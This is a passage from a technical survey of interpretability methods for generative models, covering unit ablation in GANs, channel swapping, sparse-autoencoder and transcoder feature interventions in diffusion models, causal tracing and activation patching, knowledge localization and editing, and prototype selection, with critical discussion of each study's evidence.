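This formula compares the picture after insertion with the picture after ablation, and leaves out the baseline output. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of a picture, 4% after ablation and 40% after insertion. The effect before scaling is 36 percentage points, but 30 of those come from insertion. A set of units that can produce trees but rarely does so in normal use might therefore score well. To learn what produced the trees in an ordinary picture, we should look only at the fall from 10% to 4%.

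Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Instead of testing sets one by one, the program gives each unit a number α between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it. A partial ablation multiplies the unit's value by 1 − α, and a partial insertion replaces it with αk + (1 − α)r. The program then looks for the α values that minimise

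−δ(α) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect, the second penalises large α values, and λ sets the balance between them. The search starts with each unit's α proportional to its IoU, then improves the α values by gradient descent over many random vectors and positions. Half of the training positions already contain the object, and the other half are places where inserting all the units would create it. Without this selection, most of the training for an object such as a door would use irrelevant positions, such as patches of sky.

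Bau and colleagues wanted a minimal set, but this penalty shrinks α values, usually not to zero. They therefore chose to keep the 20 units with the largest values, and the sets are small mainly because of that choice.

### Trees, doors and artifacts

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of ablation in a model that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units that best matched trees cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had covered them.

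Bau and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the generator computes what is behind a tree before drawing the tree over it. They may be right, but the final pictures would look the same if the later layers generated a wall only when the signal for a tree was missing.

Some objects were much harder to remove. In conference rooms, Bau and colleagues could erase most of the people, curtains and windows by ablating 20 units for each, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as the tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues propose that the generator has learned that a conference room must have chairs and a bedroom must have windows. A simpler possibility is that more than 20 units help draw these objects. In other generators, 31 units matched tables or parts of tables, and 65 matched sofas. Ablating the same share of each object's units,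 instead of the same number, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The door experiment shows that an effect can depend heavily on its surroundings. The researchers forced 20 door units on at single positions in church pictures. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, with a size and style that suited the wall, but almost nothing changed if it was in the sky or on a tree. The same change in the fourth layer had a smaller effect on the last layers near trees and sky than on buildings, so the later layers evidently dampen the signal where a door would make no sense. Averaging over all positions would therefore understate the door units' effect on buildings.

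Bau and colleagues also used ablation to repair pictures. They looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most and picked out 20 units that went with visible flaws, which took about ten minutes. They then generated 10,000 pictures in which these units were highly active and compared three versions:

| Version | Distance from real photographs (FID) | Raters who found it more realistic than the original |
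|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. The random units are a good control because they show that removing an arbitrary set of 20 units does not improve image quality. However, the table covers images chosen because the faulty units were active in them, so the improvement across all of the generator's images would presumably be smaller.

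An automatic method scored each unit by the FID of the pictures that activated it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also among the 20 that people had picked.

### Making hybrids without labels

*GAN Dissection* needs a segmentation model, so it can only test for objects that someone has already named. Besserve and colleagues do without labels by swapping values between two pictures. They call a unit a channel, and their procedure for a group of channels C is as follows:

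1. Draw two starting vectors, z₁ and z₂, and generate a picture from each.
2. Record the values that the channels in C took while the model generated the second picture.
3. Run the model again from z₁, but give the channels in C the recorded values.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the picture.

The result is a hybrid, with some features from each original. If C controls hair, for example, the first person should get the second person's hair. To find out which part of the picture C affects, Besserve and colleagues repeat this with many pairs and compute an influence map:

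IM(C) = average over z₁ and z₂ of |Y(z₁, with C from z₂) − Y(z₁)|

Y(z₁) is the first original image, and the subtraction is pixel by pixel. The absolute value is needed because a swap may brighten a pixel in one pair and darken it in another. If the changes were +40 and −40, an ordinary average would be zero, but the influence map would show 40. The map shows where a group has an effect but not what the effect is, so a group that changes eye colour and one that closes the eyes could have similar maps.

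The method starts with a separate map for each channel and then groups channels with similar maps. It smooths each map and marks the quarter of the pixels with the highest values. It puts the marked maps into a matrix S, with one row per channel and one column per pixel, and applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds two smaller matrices such that

S ≈ WH

Each of the K rows of H is a template map, and W records how much each template contributes to each channel. Both matrices are non-negative, so templates can only add to each other, and they therefore tend to correspond to separate parts of the picture. Each channel belongs to the cluster of the template that contributes most to it.

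The program always marks a quarter of the pixels, so a channel with hardly any effect counts as much as a powerful one. Besserve and colleagues prove that the factorisation finds the right groups in a simplified generator. The proof assumes that each group depends on its own part of the starting vector and affects some area that no other group affects. Real generators might not meet either condition.

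### When can a group of channels be swapped safely?

The aim is to find groups that can change independently. Let V be the set of all combinations of values that a layer can produce from some starting vector. Let V_C be the set of values that the channels in C can take, and V_rest the same for the other channels. The group C is modular if

V = V_C × V_rest

A group of channels in a layer is modular if any values it can have may occur together with any values the other channels can have. Suppose a layer has two channels, A and B, and each can be 1 or 5. B is modular if all four combinations occur, but not if only (1, 1) and (5, 5) do.

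When a group is modular, every hybrid made with it is a picture that the unaltered model could have generated from some other starting vector. Besserve and colleagues call such an output faithful, but "on-distribution counterfactual" is a clearer name, since "faithful" has a different meaning when applied to explanations. An output meets the definition if the model could produce it at all, even if only once in a trillion runs.

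A group of channels is guaranteed to be modular if it shares no part of the starting vector with the others. In an ordinary GAN or VAE, the first layer mixes all the numbers in the vector, so this guarantee rarely applies. The researchers instead make hybrids and check whether they look right.

### Faces, koalas and teddy bears

Besserve and colleagues first studied a VAE trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Its channels fell into three clusters, corresponding to the background, the face and the hair. Swapping the face cluster gave one person another's facial features but kept the hair, with no visible seams.

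To check the number of clusters, they divided the channels at random into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so that the runs had one part in common. With three clusters, the runs agreed on more than 90% of the shared channels, but with four, agreement fell considerably. This supports choosing three over four, though some of the drop is expected because two runs agree by chance less often when there are more clusters. Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the clusters are modular, because a perfectly repeatable grouping can still split up channels that need to change together.

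The clusters in two other face generators were less tidy. In DCGAN, one cluster combined the eyes and mouth with the top of the head. In BEGAN, a more advanced GAN, one cluster transferred hair while the other two controlled different features of the face. BEGAN's hybrids were 2 to 16% further from real photographs than its ordinary pictures, as measured by FID. This is a small loss of quality, but FID compares whole sets of pictures, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular hybrid is on-distribution.

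Faces suit this method because the eyes and hair are in roughly the same place in every picture. The influence maps average over pixel positions, so they would be blurrier if objects appeared in different places. BigGAN, which generates many kinds of objects and animals, is a harder test. Besserve and colleagues still combined a cockerel with the background from an ostrich picture. Hybrids of a koala and a teddy bear included a teddy bear in a tree and a teddy bear with a koala's colouring. These examples don't show how often the method works. In one block of BigGAN, swapping one of the three clusters gave noticeably worse pictures.

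The method needs no labels, but people still chose the number of clusters, which layers to alter, which pairs of classes to combine and the threshold for the maps. They also named the clusters after looking at them. In BEGAN and BigGAN, they changed two successive layers at once because changing a single layer had little effect. *GAN Dissection* also relies on human choices, including the list of objects, the layer, the limit of 20 units and, in the main repair experiment, the artifact units.

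### Putting a model into a state it never enters

Unlike deleting a word from a prompt, ablating a channel by setting it to zero can send the next layer a signal far stronger than any in training. Suppose a channel's value is always between 3 and 5, and the next layer responds to its distance from 4. That distance is normally at most 1, but setting the channel to zero makes it 4. If the picture is badly distorted as a result, the cause may be the unusual signal rather than the loss of what the channel normally does.

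Researchers who study language models have the same problem. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) both point out that zero is an arbitrary value for an internal part. One alternative is to use the part's average value, but this may be just as unnatural. If a channel is always either −1 or 1, its average is zero, which never occurs. Another is to use a value recorded during a different run, as Besserve and colleagues do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls this probably the most principled choice, because the recorded values occurred naturally. (Some researchers use recorded values in the opposite direction, to repair a run that they have deliberately corrupted.)

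Zero is sometimes a reasonable choice. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to zero in image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. Zero may also be reasonable for the tree units in *GAN Dissection*, since Bau and colleagues selected units whose values are high where there are trees and lower elsewhere. For such a unit, zero may be close to its normal value in a picture without trees.

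Swapping in recorded values reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each half of the hybrid state can be natural even when the combination is not. In the toy example where A and B are always equal, copying B from another run can give (1, 5), a pair that never occurs in a normal run. A later layer that uses the difference between A and B, which is normally zero, will then receive a 4. The definition of modularity excludes such cases, but they are hard to check for in a layer with hundreds of channels. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a swap replaces one of several values that normally vary together. It found that a wide range of intervention methods often put networks into unnatural states.

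An unnatural state doesn't always lead to a wrong conclusion. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews the evidence and distinguishes harmless cases from pernicious ones. One worry is that an intervention produces the expected output through a pathway that is dormant in normal use, though researchers disagree about how common this is. The image would then seem to confirm the explanation, and nothing in it would reveal the mistake.

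Besserve and colleagues want some hybrids to go beyond what the model would normally produce, such as an object against a background it never appeared with in training. This is a sensible aim for editing pictures, but a hybrid that the model could never have generated is weaker evidence for explaining the pictures it does generate.

### From units to learned features

A single unit in a modern network often responds to several unrelated things, so switching it off has several effects at once. Many researchers now use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find better parts to alter. An SAE is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's internal values h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

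h ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ

Each f is a fixed list of numbers, and each s is the strength of that feature in the current picture. Most strengths are zero. To switch a feature on or off, researchers add or subtract a multiple of its f and let the model continue.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model. They describe their interventions as similar to those in *GAN Dissection*, but applied to features instead of units. In their main test, which also resembles the hybrids, they run the model twice from the same noise, for example once with the prompt "a cute little pig with big eyes" and once with "a cute little bunny with big eyes". A segmentation model finds the animal in each picture. They then repeat the bunny run, subtracting some of the bunny's strongest features and adding some of the pig's, and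 get an animal with traits of both.

They score the result by its similarity to the pig prompt and by how much the whole picture has changed. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features came closer to the new prompt than individual units did for the same amount of change. SAE features also beat a simpler method that copies all of the block's activity in the area. Deleting objects was the exception. A common failure was that the object moved to another part of the picture, which would count as a success if only its original position were measured. The test used 20 to 47 examples for each kind of edit, and in all of them both pictures showed everything their prompts asked for, so the results may be worse for pictures the model gets partly wrong.

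The features also suggest that different blocks of the model handle different kinds of change. Most of the features that the method selected for changes of colour, material, background and style came from one block, while most of those for changes to objects and details came from another.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, ask how much a single feature can do. A user types a description such as "red dress", and the program looks for the feature whose most strongly activating image patches best match it. A better version of the search subtracts the description "dress" first, so that it finds a feature for red and not one for dresses. The program adds this feature within the outline of the dress and leaves the prompt and the noise unchanged. The benchmark has 1,000 such cases. This table gives average results for one of the models, SANA-Sprint, with both scores multiplied by 1,000:

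| Change | Gain in match to the description, inside the outline | Change outside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 |
| Adding the full difference between two runs | 38.8 | 147.4 |
| Adding one feature, from the best of 15 dictionaries | 33.4 | 165.6 |

The single feature achieved 86% of the gain from the full difference (33.4 out of 38.8), even though finding the full difference requires generating the target picture first. It also changed the rest of the picture less than half as much as a new prompt did with the same noise, partly because the researchers confined the intervention to the outline. The rest of the picture still changed because the model's later layers share information between areas.

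The 86% is probably slightly too high. For each case, Xu and colleagues tried several strengths and kept the one with the highest gain. The same embedding model, SigLIP 2, both chose the feature and measured the gain, so its mistakes could inflate the result, just as the contradiction classifier's mistakes could for CELL. Higher strengths can also change more of the image outside the outline. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled that change without improving the match.

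Adding a feature shows that it can turn a dress red. To find out whether the feature is what made a dress red in an ordinary picture, we need to remove it. Likewise, inserting tree units doesn't explain the trees that were already there.

### Suppressing features in FLUX

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this in FLUX.1 schnell, a diffusion model that generates a picture in four steps. Its features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to imitate the calculation that part of a layer performs. This lets the researchers draw a graph of which earlier features raise or lower a later one. They test the graph by multiplying a feature's strength by a factor α and comparing the resulting picture with the baseline from the same seed. In the main experiments, annotators labelled the pairs without knowing which intervention had produced them, which is clearly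 better than having the researchers judge their own examples.

Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from 88.9% of pictures. In a separate test, suppressing them in the first two steps removed the cat in 72.2% of cases, but suppressing them in the last two steps never did.

The graph also contained a feature that is active for the word "dog" and appears to suppress cat features. Reversing this feature alone never turned a dog into a cat in 36 attempts. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog 29 times but produced only one cat. Doing both produced a cat 13 times, even with weaker interventions. The two kinds of features seem to work together, and someone who tested each alone would have concluded that neither had much to do with cats. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the intervention strengths differed between tests, so the comparison was not perfectly controlled.

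The word "suppress" is a little misleading. Setting α to 0 would remove a feature, but the single-feature cat and dog tests used −60, which flips the feature's sign and multiplies it by 60. Transcoder features are never negative in normal use, so these interventions put the model in a state it doesn't enter on its own. They are good evidence that a feature can affect generated cats, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed to the cat in the original image.

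The runs also differ because altering a feature requires replacing part of the layer with its transcoder, which is only an approximation. A baseline that used the transcoder with α set to 1 would isolate the effect of altering the feature. The approximation probably does little harm here, since reversing the dog feature alone left the pictures looking the same.

The most informative experiment concerns colour. FLUX tends to draw stop signs and ladybirds in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. Mazur and colleagues suppressed a feature for red together with three others, which they chose in four different ways. They used eight prompts and 30 seeds, with α at −80. The figures are percentages of pictures:

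| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Red, plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Red, plus the three that stood out most against a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Red, plus the three most often active with it | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Red, plus three from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

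Scoring the pictures only for red would have ranked the fourth row first, although its method destroyed the object in three-quarters of them. The features from the graph did best overall, but their lead over the fifth row in producing the requested colour was not statistically significant. They had a clearer advantage in destroying fewer objects, though this gap was smaller when a vision-language model relabelled the pictures.

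Even the features from the graph destroyed the object in all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry. Perhaps redness is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable to the model, or perhaps −80 was too strong for that prompt. Trying a range of values, starting from 0, would help to tell which. On two other models, FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the graph's features again destroyed fewer objects than the features most often active with red, but the rate was 7.2% on the first and 33.3% on the second.

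## Corrupting a run and restoring it layer by layer

Suppressing a feature tests whether an output depends on it. Causal tracing works in the other direction: researchers damage a run so that the model loses some content, then look for a layer that can bring the content back. The method needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives the baseline output. The program saves each layer's activations, which are the values the layer outputs.
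2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent the subject of the prompt, so the model can hardly tell what the subject is.
3. In the restored run, the program repeats the corrupted run but replaces one layer's activations with those from the clean run. The later layers continue from there.

If the content returns, researchers conclude that the restored layer carries it. For a language model, the restoration effect is

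R = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

where p is the probability of the original answer. R is 0 if restoring the layer makes no difference and 1 if it repairs the answer completely.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring layer A raised it to 0.4 and restoring layer B raised it to 0.6, R would be 0.399/0.922, or 43%, for A and 65% for B. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the model's knowledge. B's clean activations may already include information computed in layer A.

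### Where GPT-2 recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Over 1,000 statements, adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's original internal state at one layer, for the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

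They also separately restored attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token on its own. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention layers only 1.6.

A layer could restore the answer just by passing on what earlier layers had computed. To test this, Meng and colleagues restored an early state while holding the later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then stopped helping, which is good evidence that the MLP layers contribute to recalling the fact. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers store facts, and conjectured that any one of them could store a given fact equally well.

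### Tracing Stable Diffusion

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method to Stable Diffusion v1.4, which has two main parts. A text encoder from CLIP turns the caption into a list of numbers for each token. An image network called a UNet then does the denoising, and receives the encoded caption through its cross-attention layers.

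They traced the two parts separately. In the UNet, they restored one of its 70 layers at a time, at every denoising step. In the text encoder, which has 12 self-attention layers and 12 MLP layers, they restored one layer at one token and passed the result to the UNet. The captions covered four attributes:

| Attribute | Example | Captions | One UNet layer that restored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A photo of a vase in a room | 168 | A residual layer in the first half |
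| Style | An airplane in the style of Van Gogh | 560 | The first self-attention layer |
| Colour | A blue car | 560 | A feedforward layer in the first half |
| Action | A giraffe eating | 56 | A cross-attention layer in the middle |

They also wrote captions about viewpoint and the number of objects, but mostly set them aside because Stable Diffusion often gets both wrong. Restoring a layer can't bring back something that was missing from the clean run.

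A picture has no single correct answer whose probability we can measure, so Basu and colleagues used CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption. They defined the effect of a layer as

|CLIPScore(restored picture, caption) − CLIPScore(corrupted picture, caption)|

If the corrupted picture scores 0.20 and the restored one 0.27, the effect, measured as an absolute difference, is 0.07. It would also be 0.07 if restoration made the picture worse and lowered the score to 0.13. In practice, layers were ranked by the score of the restored picture alone, which avoids this problem because the corrupted picture is the same for every layer.

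To set a threshold for the scores, they had people judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute. They identified the layers that worked for all ten prompts and used the lowest average score among those layers as the threshold. This threshold is lenient because it counts any layer that scores at least as high as the weakest successful one, and it may make knowledge look more widely spread than it is.

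In the UNet, the layers that restored the content differed between attributes and were scattered through the network, with more in the second half. Most cross-attention layers restored little. This surprised Basu and colleagues because the caption enters the UNet through these layers. However, when only one of them is restored, all the others still receive a corrupted caption.

The layers that did restore an object may have carried a partly finished picture of it. In a further test, the researchers replaced the whole caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, and restoring a single residual layer still brought the object back. That layer's clean activations came from a run in which the object was already taking shape. The test therefore shows that those activations contained enough to draw the object, but not that the layer's weights store the model's knowledge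 of what the object looks like.

The result was much simpler in the text encoder, where only the output of the first self-attention layer at the subject's last token restored the picture. This held for all four attributes, and the larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion v2.1 gave the same result. However, the noise reaches this layer first, so restoring it may work partly by undoing the damage before it spreads.

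### Newer models and a different test

The tidy result did not last. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), a group that included several of the same researchers traced more models:

| Model | Restoring states in the text encoder | Restoring layers in the UNet |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | One | Many |
| SD-XL | No single state | About 5% of layers, scattered |
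| DeepFloyd | No single state | None with a strong effect |

They suggest that a single state appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. DeepFloyd uses T5 instead. SD-XL combines two CLIP encoders, so restoring a layer in one might not be enough if the other is still corrupted.

They therefore proposed another method, LocoGen, which starts from the clean run. A few neighbouring cross-attention layers receive a different prompt while the rest receive the original. For example, most layers might get "A house in the style of Van Gogh" while two get "a painting". If Van Gogh's style disappears, those two layers control it. LocoGen tries every group of neighbouring layers of a given size and looks for the smallest size that works. With groups of three in SD-XL, it tests 68 groups instead of the 54,740 possible sets of three layers.

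In Stable Diffusion v1.5, two layers were enough to control style, and an earlier pair controlled both objects and facts, such as who the British monarch is. SD-XL needed three to five of its 70 cross-attention layers, depending on the attribute. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt, and differed even between two facts of the same type, who the British monarch is and who the US president is. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from before and after the swap, and confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of their judgements.

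Cross-attention layers can control a lot even though restoring them did little, because the two methods test different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring part of a corrupted run tests whether that part is sufficient, while corrupting part of a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If a picture needs two layers to work together, corrupting either will spoil it, but restoring only one won't repair it. If either layer is enough alone, as with redundant words in a prompt, the results are reversed. A researcher who runs only one of the tests can easily miss an important layer.

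### Diffusion transformers

Many newer image models replace the UNet with a diffusion transformer, a stack of similar blocks. In some, including Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX, text and image tokens share attention layers, and each block changes the text tokens before passing them on. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, point out that LocoGen's kind of swap doesn't suit these models, because later layers normally receive text tokens that earlier layers have modified. They instead record what each attention layer computes from the text in a run with one prompt, and insert it into the same layer in a run with another prompt.

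Their aim was to find the layers that determine the words written inside a picture, such as on a sign. They inserted activations from a prompt that asked for a different word, then used text-recognition software to compare the result with both words. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Layers changed | Match with original word | Match with new word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 3 of 70 | Fell from 0.35 to 0.19 | Rose from 0.21 to 0.32 |
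| DeepFloyd | 1 of 22 | Fell from 0.55 to 0.26 | Rose from 0.24 to 0.48 |
| SD3 | 1 of 24 | Fell from 0.54 to 0.27 | Rose from 0.23 to 0.33 |

These layers hold less than 1% of each model's parameters. Changing the one layer in SD3 removed most of the original word but produced the new one poorly, so other layers probably matter too. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore go too far, for SD3, in describing these layers as solely responsible for the content of the text. The DeepFloyd result is more striking because causal tracing had found no strong restoring layer in that model. A model can therefore lack such a layer for objects or styles and still have one layer with a large influence on something more specific.

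Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, studied three models with 10 to 57 blocks. They first measured how strongly the words for a concept, such as "the Batman", affected the image tokens in each block. They then gave a neutral prompt, such as one about "a character", to the blocks where this effect was strongest, and checked whether the concept vanished.

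The answer varied with the model and the concept. Knowledge was concentrated in a few blocks in SANA but more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, changing the selected blocks removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, changing four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of artists, but removing Van Gogh's took about 12 blocks.

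Measuring the effect of words is much faster than trying every group of blocks, but slightly less accurate. In PixArt-α, the best group of six neighbouring blocks lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081, while the six blocks selected with Zarei and colleagues' method lowered it by 0.070.

Some current models also accept a reference image. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) gave FLUX.2 instructions such as "draw a couch in this color" with a coloured reference image. They then copied the text tokens' activations from a run with one reference into a run with another. The two runs used different starting noise, so shared noise could not explain any similarity. The first reference's colour carried over in 92.0% of cases and its style in 87.6%, but a person's identity carried over in only 0.7%.

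Almost all of the colour and style information was in the padding tokens, the filler that brings every prompt up to a standard length. Copying only these tokens transferred the colour in 85.0% of cases, while copying only the instruction tokens transferred it in 0.4%. The 2023 study found its one restoring state elsewhere, at the last token of the subject, although the information here came from a picture and not from the caption.

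Ge and colleagues also blocked the routes by which the reference could affect the output. They report that blocking the route from the reference to the text tokens barely affected a person's identity, but by their own figures it destroyed the identity in 45.6% of cases. Blocking the direct route from the reference to the image destroyed it in 76.7%. The text tokens evidently can't transfer an identity by themselves, but they may still help to preserve one.

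The broad finding that different attributes depend on different parts of the network has held up well across UNets, diffusion transformers and several kinds of test. The finding that restoring a single state in the text encoder can recover the output has not held up beyond the early Stable Diffusion models. Researchers now also use these tests to choose where to intervene. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for instance, uses activation patching, the general name for copying activations between runs, to help select one of FLUX.1's 57 blocks, and then steers the model at that block.

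### The choice of corruption

The results of causal tracing depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt either with random noise, as before, or by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with a replacement, where it barely stood out.

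They suspect that noise puts the model in a state it never normally enters, which is also a concern with setting units to zero. In a smaller version of GPT-2, one part of an attention layer normally helps the model notice a repeated name. When the researchers added noise, restoring this part appeared to make the predictions worse, probably because the noise had disrupted its input. But noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper result.

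Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement. They also prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, partly because harmful layers can be hard to detect from probabilities. In the Space Needle example, the right answer's probability in the corrupted run is 0.001, so restoring a harmful layer could hardly lower it further.

Activations can be copied position by position only if the two prompts have the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from damaged text, leaves some kinds of damage out of its patching tests for this reason. Such recovery also complicates causal tracing, because if the later layers have already repaired some of the damage, restoring them will add little, even if they matter in the clean run.

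The number of layers restored at once also affects the result. Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLP layers together, and Zhang and Nanda found that this gives a more pronounced peak than restoring the layers one by one and adding up the effects. The original account of factual recall may still be right, but the sharp peak that made it so persuasive is partly due to the method.

The 2023 study of Stable Diffusion also used noise. LocoGen and the methods for diffusion transformers mostly use natural alternative prompts. This is an improvement, but the results still depend on which replacement is chosen. For example, swapping "Van Gogh" for "Monet" could miss layers that handle what the two painters have in common.

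### Does tracing show where to edit?

If a layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by editing one MLP layer, and took its success as support for their account. (MEMIT, the method behind the edits to the Louvre and koalas, is its successor.)

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing a fact works better at layers where restoration has a larger effect for that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at several layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger restoration effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the restoration effect raised this only to 94.8%.

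These figures alone would be weak evidence, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much still to be explained, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. Tracing helped most clearly when the task was to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

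Their explanation is that tracing shows where information travels during a run, while editing depends on where a change can override it. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still see some use in tracing because it helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average. The result also fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact, but under that conjecture we can no longer expect tracing a particular fact to show which layer to edit.

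A successful edit also does not prove that the behaviour was located where the edit was made. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examined a method for making a language model more truthful. The method uses classifiers to choose which 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the separate units within its attention layers) to edit. With the original way of editing, editing these heads worked far better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and for five of them the edit worked as well as retraining the whole model.

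This is only one behaviour in one model, and the heads were chosen using classifiers rather than causal tracing. Still, it is a strong warning, since a trained edit can apparently change a model's behaviour through many parts of its network. One reason is redundancy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that models can represent the same information in many components. Ge and colleagues likewise suspect that backup pathways explain why their interventions on colour and style sometimes failed.

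Tracing and editing agree better in early image models. In 2023, Basu and colleagues used a formula to edit one layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that it treated one phrase as another. Editing the first self-attention layer removed styles and objects, but editing any of the other 11 did not. An edit trained for each layer might have worked in more places, as it did for Wang and Veitch.

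In their 2024 study, similar edits at the layers LocoGen found worked on Stable Diffusion and SD-XL but not on DeepFloyd. The researchers attribute the failure to changing only the last token of the subject, because DeepFloyd's encoder also puts important information in later tokens. If so, the failed edits don't show that LocoGen chose the wrong layers.

Zarei and colleagues found that retraining nine of PixArt-α's 28 blocks taught it a new subject better than retraining the whole model did. Retraining fewer blocks may help regardless of which ones are chosen, so their main comparison doesn't show that the choice of these nine mattered. Retraining nine random blocks would test this more directly.

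The 2023 edits are the clearest evidence that a layer can restore an output without storing the knowledge behind it. After Basu and colleagues replaced "Eiffel Tower" with "Taj Mahal" in the text encoder, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. After they removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced it. The image network could still generate both, and the edits had changed only which words led to them.

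## Choosing prototypes that represent a model

A contrast pair shows the effect of one perturbation on one prompt with one draw of noise. In their survey, Poché and colleagues call explanations of single outputs local and explanations of a model's general behaviour global. Printing 1,000 pairs wouldn't give us a global explanation, because nobody could take them in. Sorting the pairs into groups and printing one prototype from each, with the group's size, is more practical. For the fisherman, one prototype might represent 650 runs in which deleting "old" made the man younger, and another might represent 250 in which his age hardly changed.

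Prototypes can also be single outputs or training images. Poché and colleagues note that most methods select prototypes without using the model, so the prototypes summarise the dataset. Prototypes can explain a model only if their selection depends on something the model does.

### Two ways to choose examples

Two common selection rules are k-centre and k-dispersion. Both choose a set S of k items, using some distance d between items:

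k-centre: minimise the largest value, over all items x, of the distance from x to the nearest item in S

k-dispersion: maximise the smallest distance between any two items in S

k-centre leaves no item far from an example, while k-dispersion makes the examples as different from each other as possible. (Another version of k-dispersion maximises the total distance between them.) Suppose we have six pictures of a handwritten 0 and describe each by its slant in degrees. The rules choose different pictures, and adding one odd picture changes both choices:

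| Slants | Number chosen | k-centre | k-dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 1 and 9 | 0 and 10 |
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10, 30 | 2 | 30, and either 2 or 8 | 0 and 30 |
| 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10, 30 | 3 | 1, 9 and 30 | 0, 10 and 30 |

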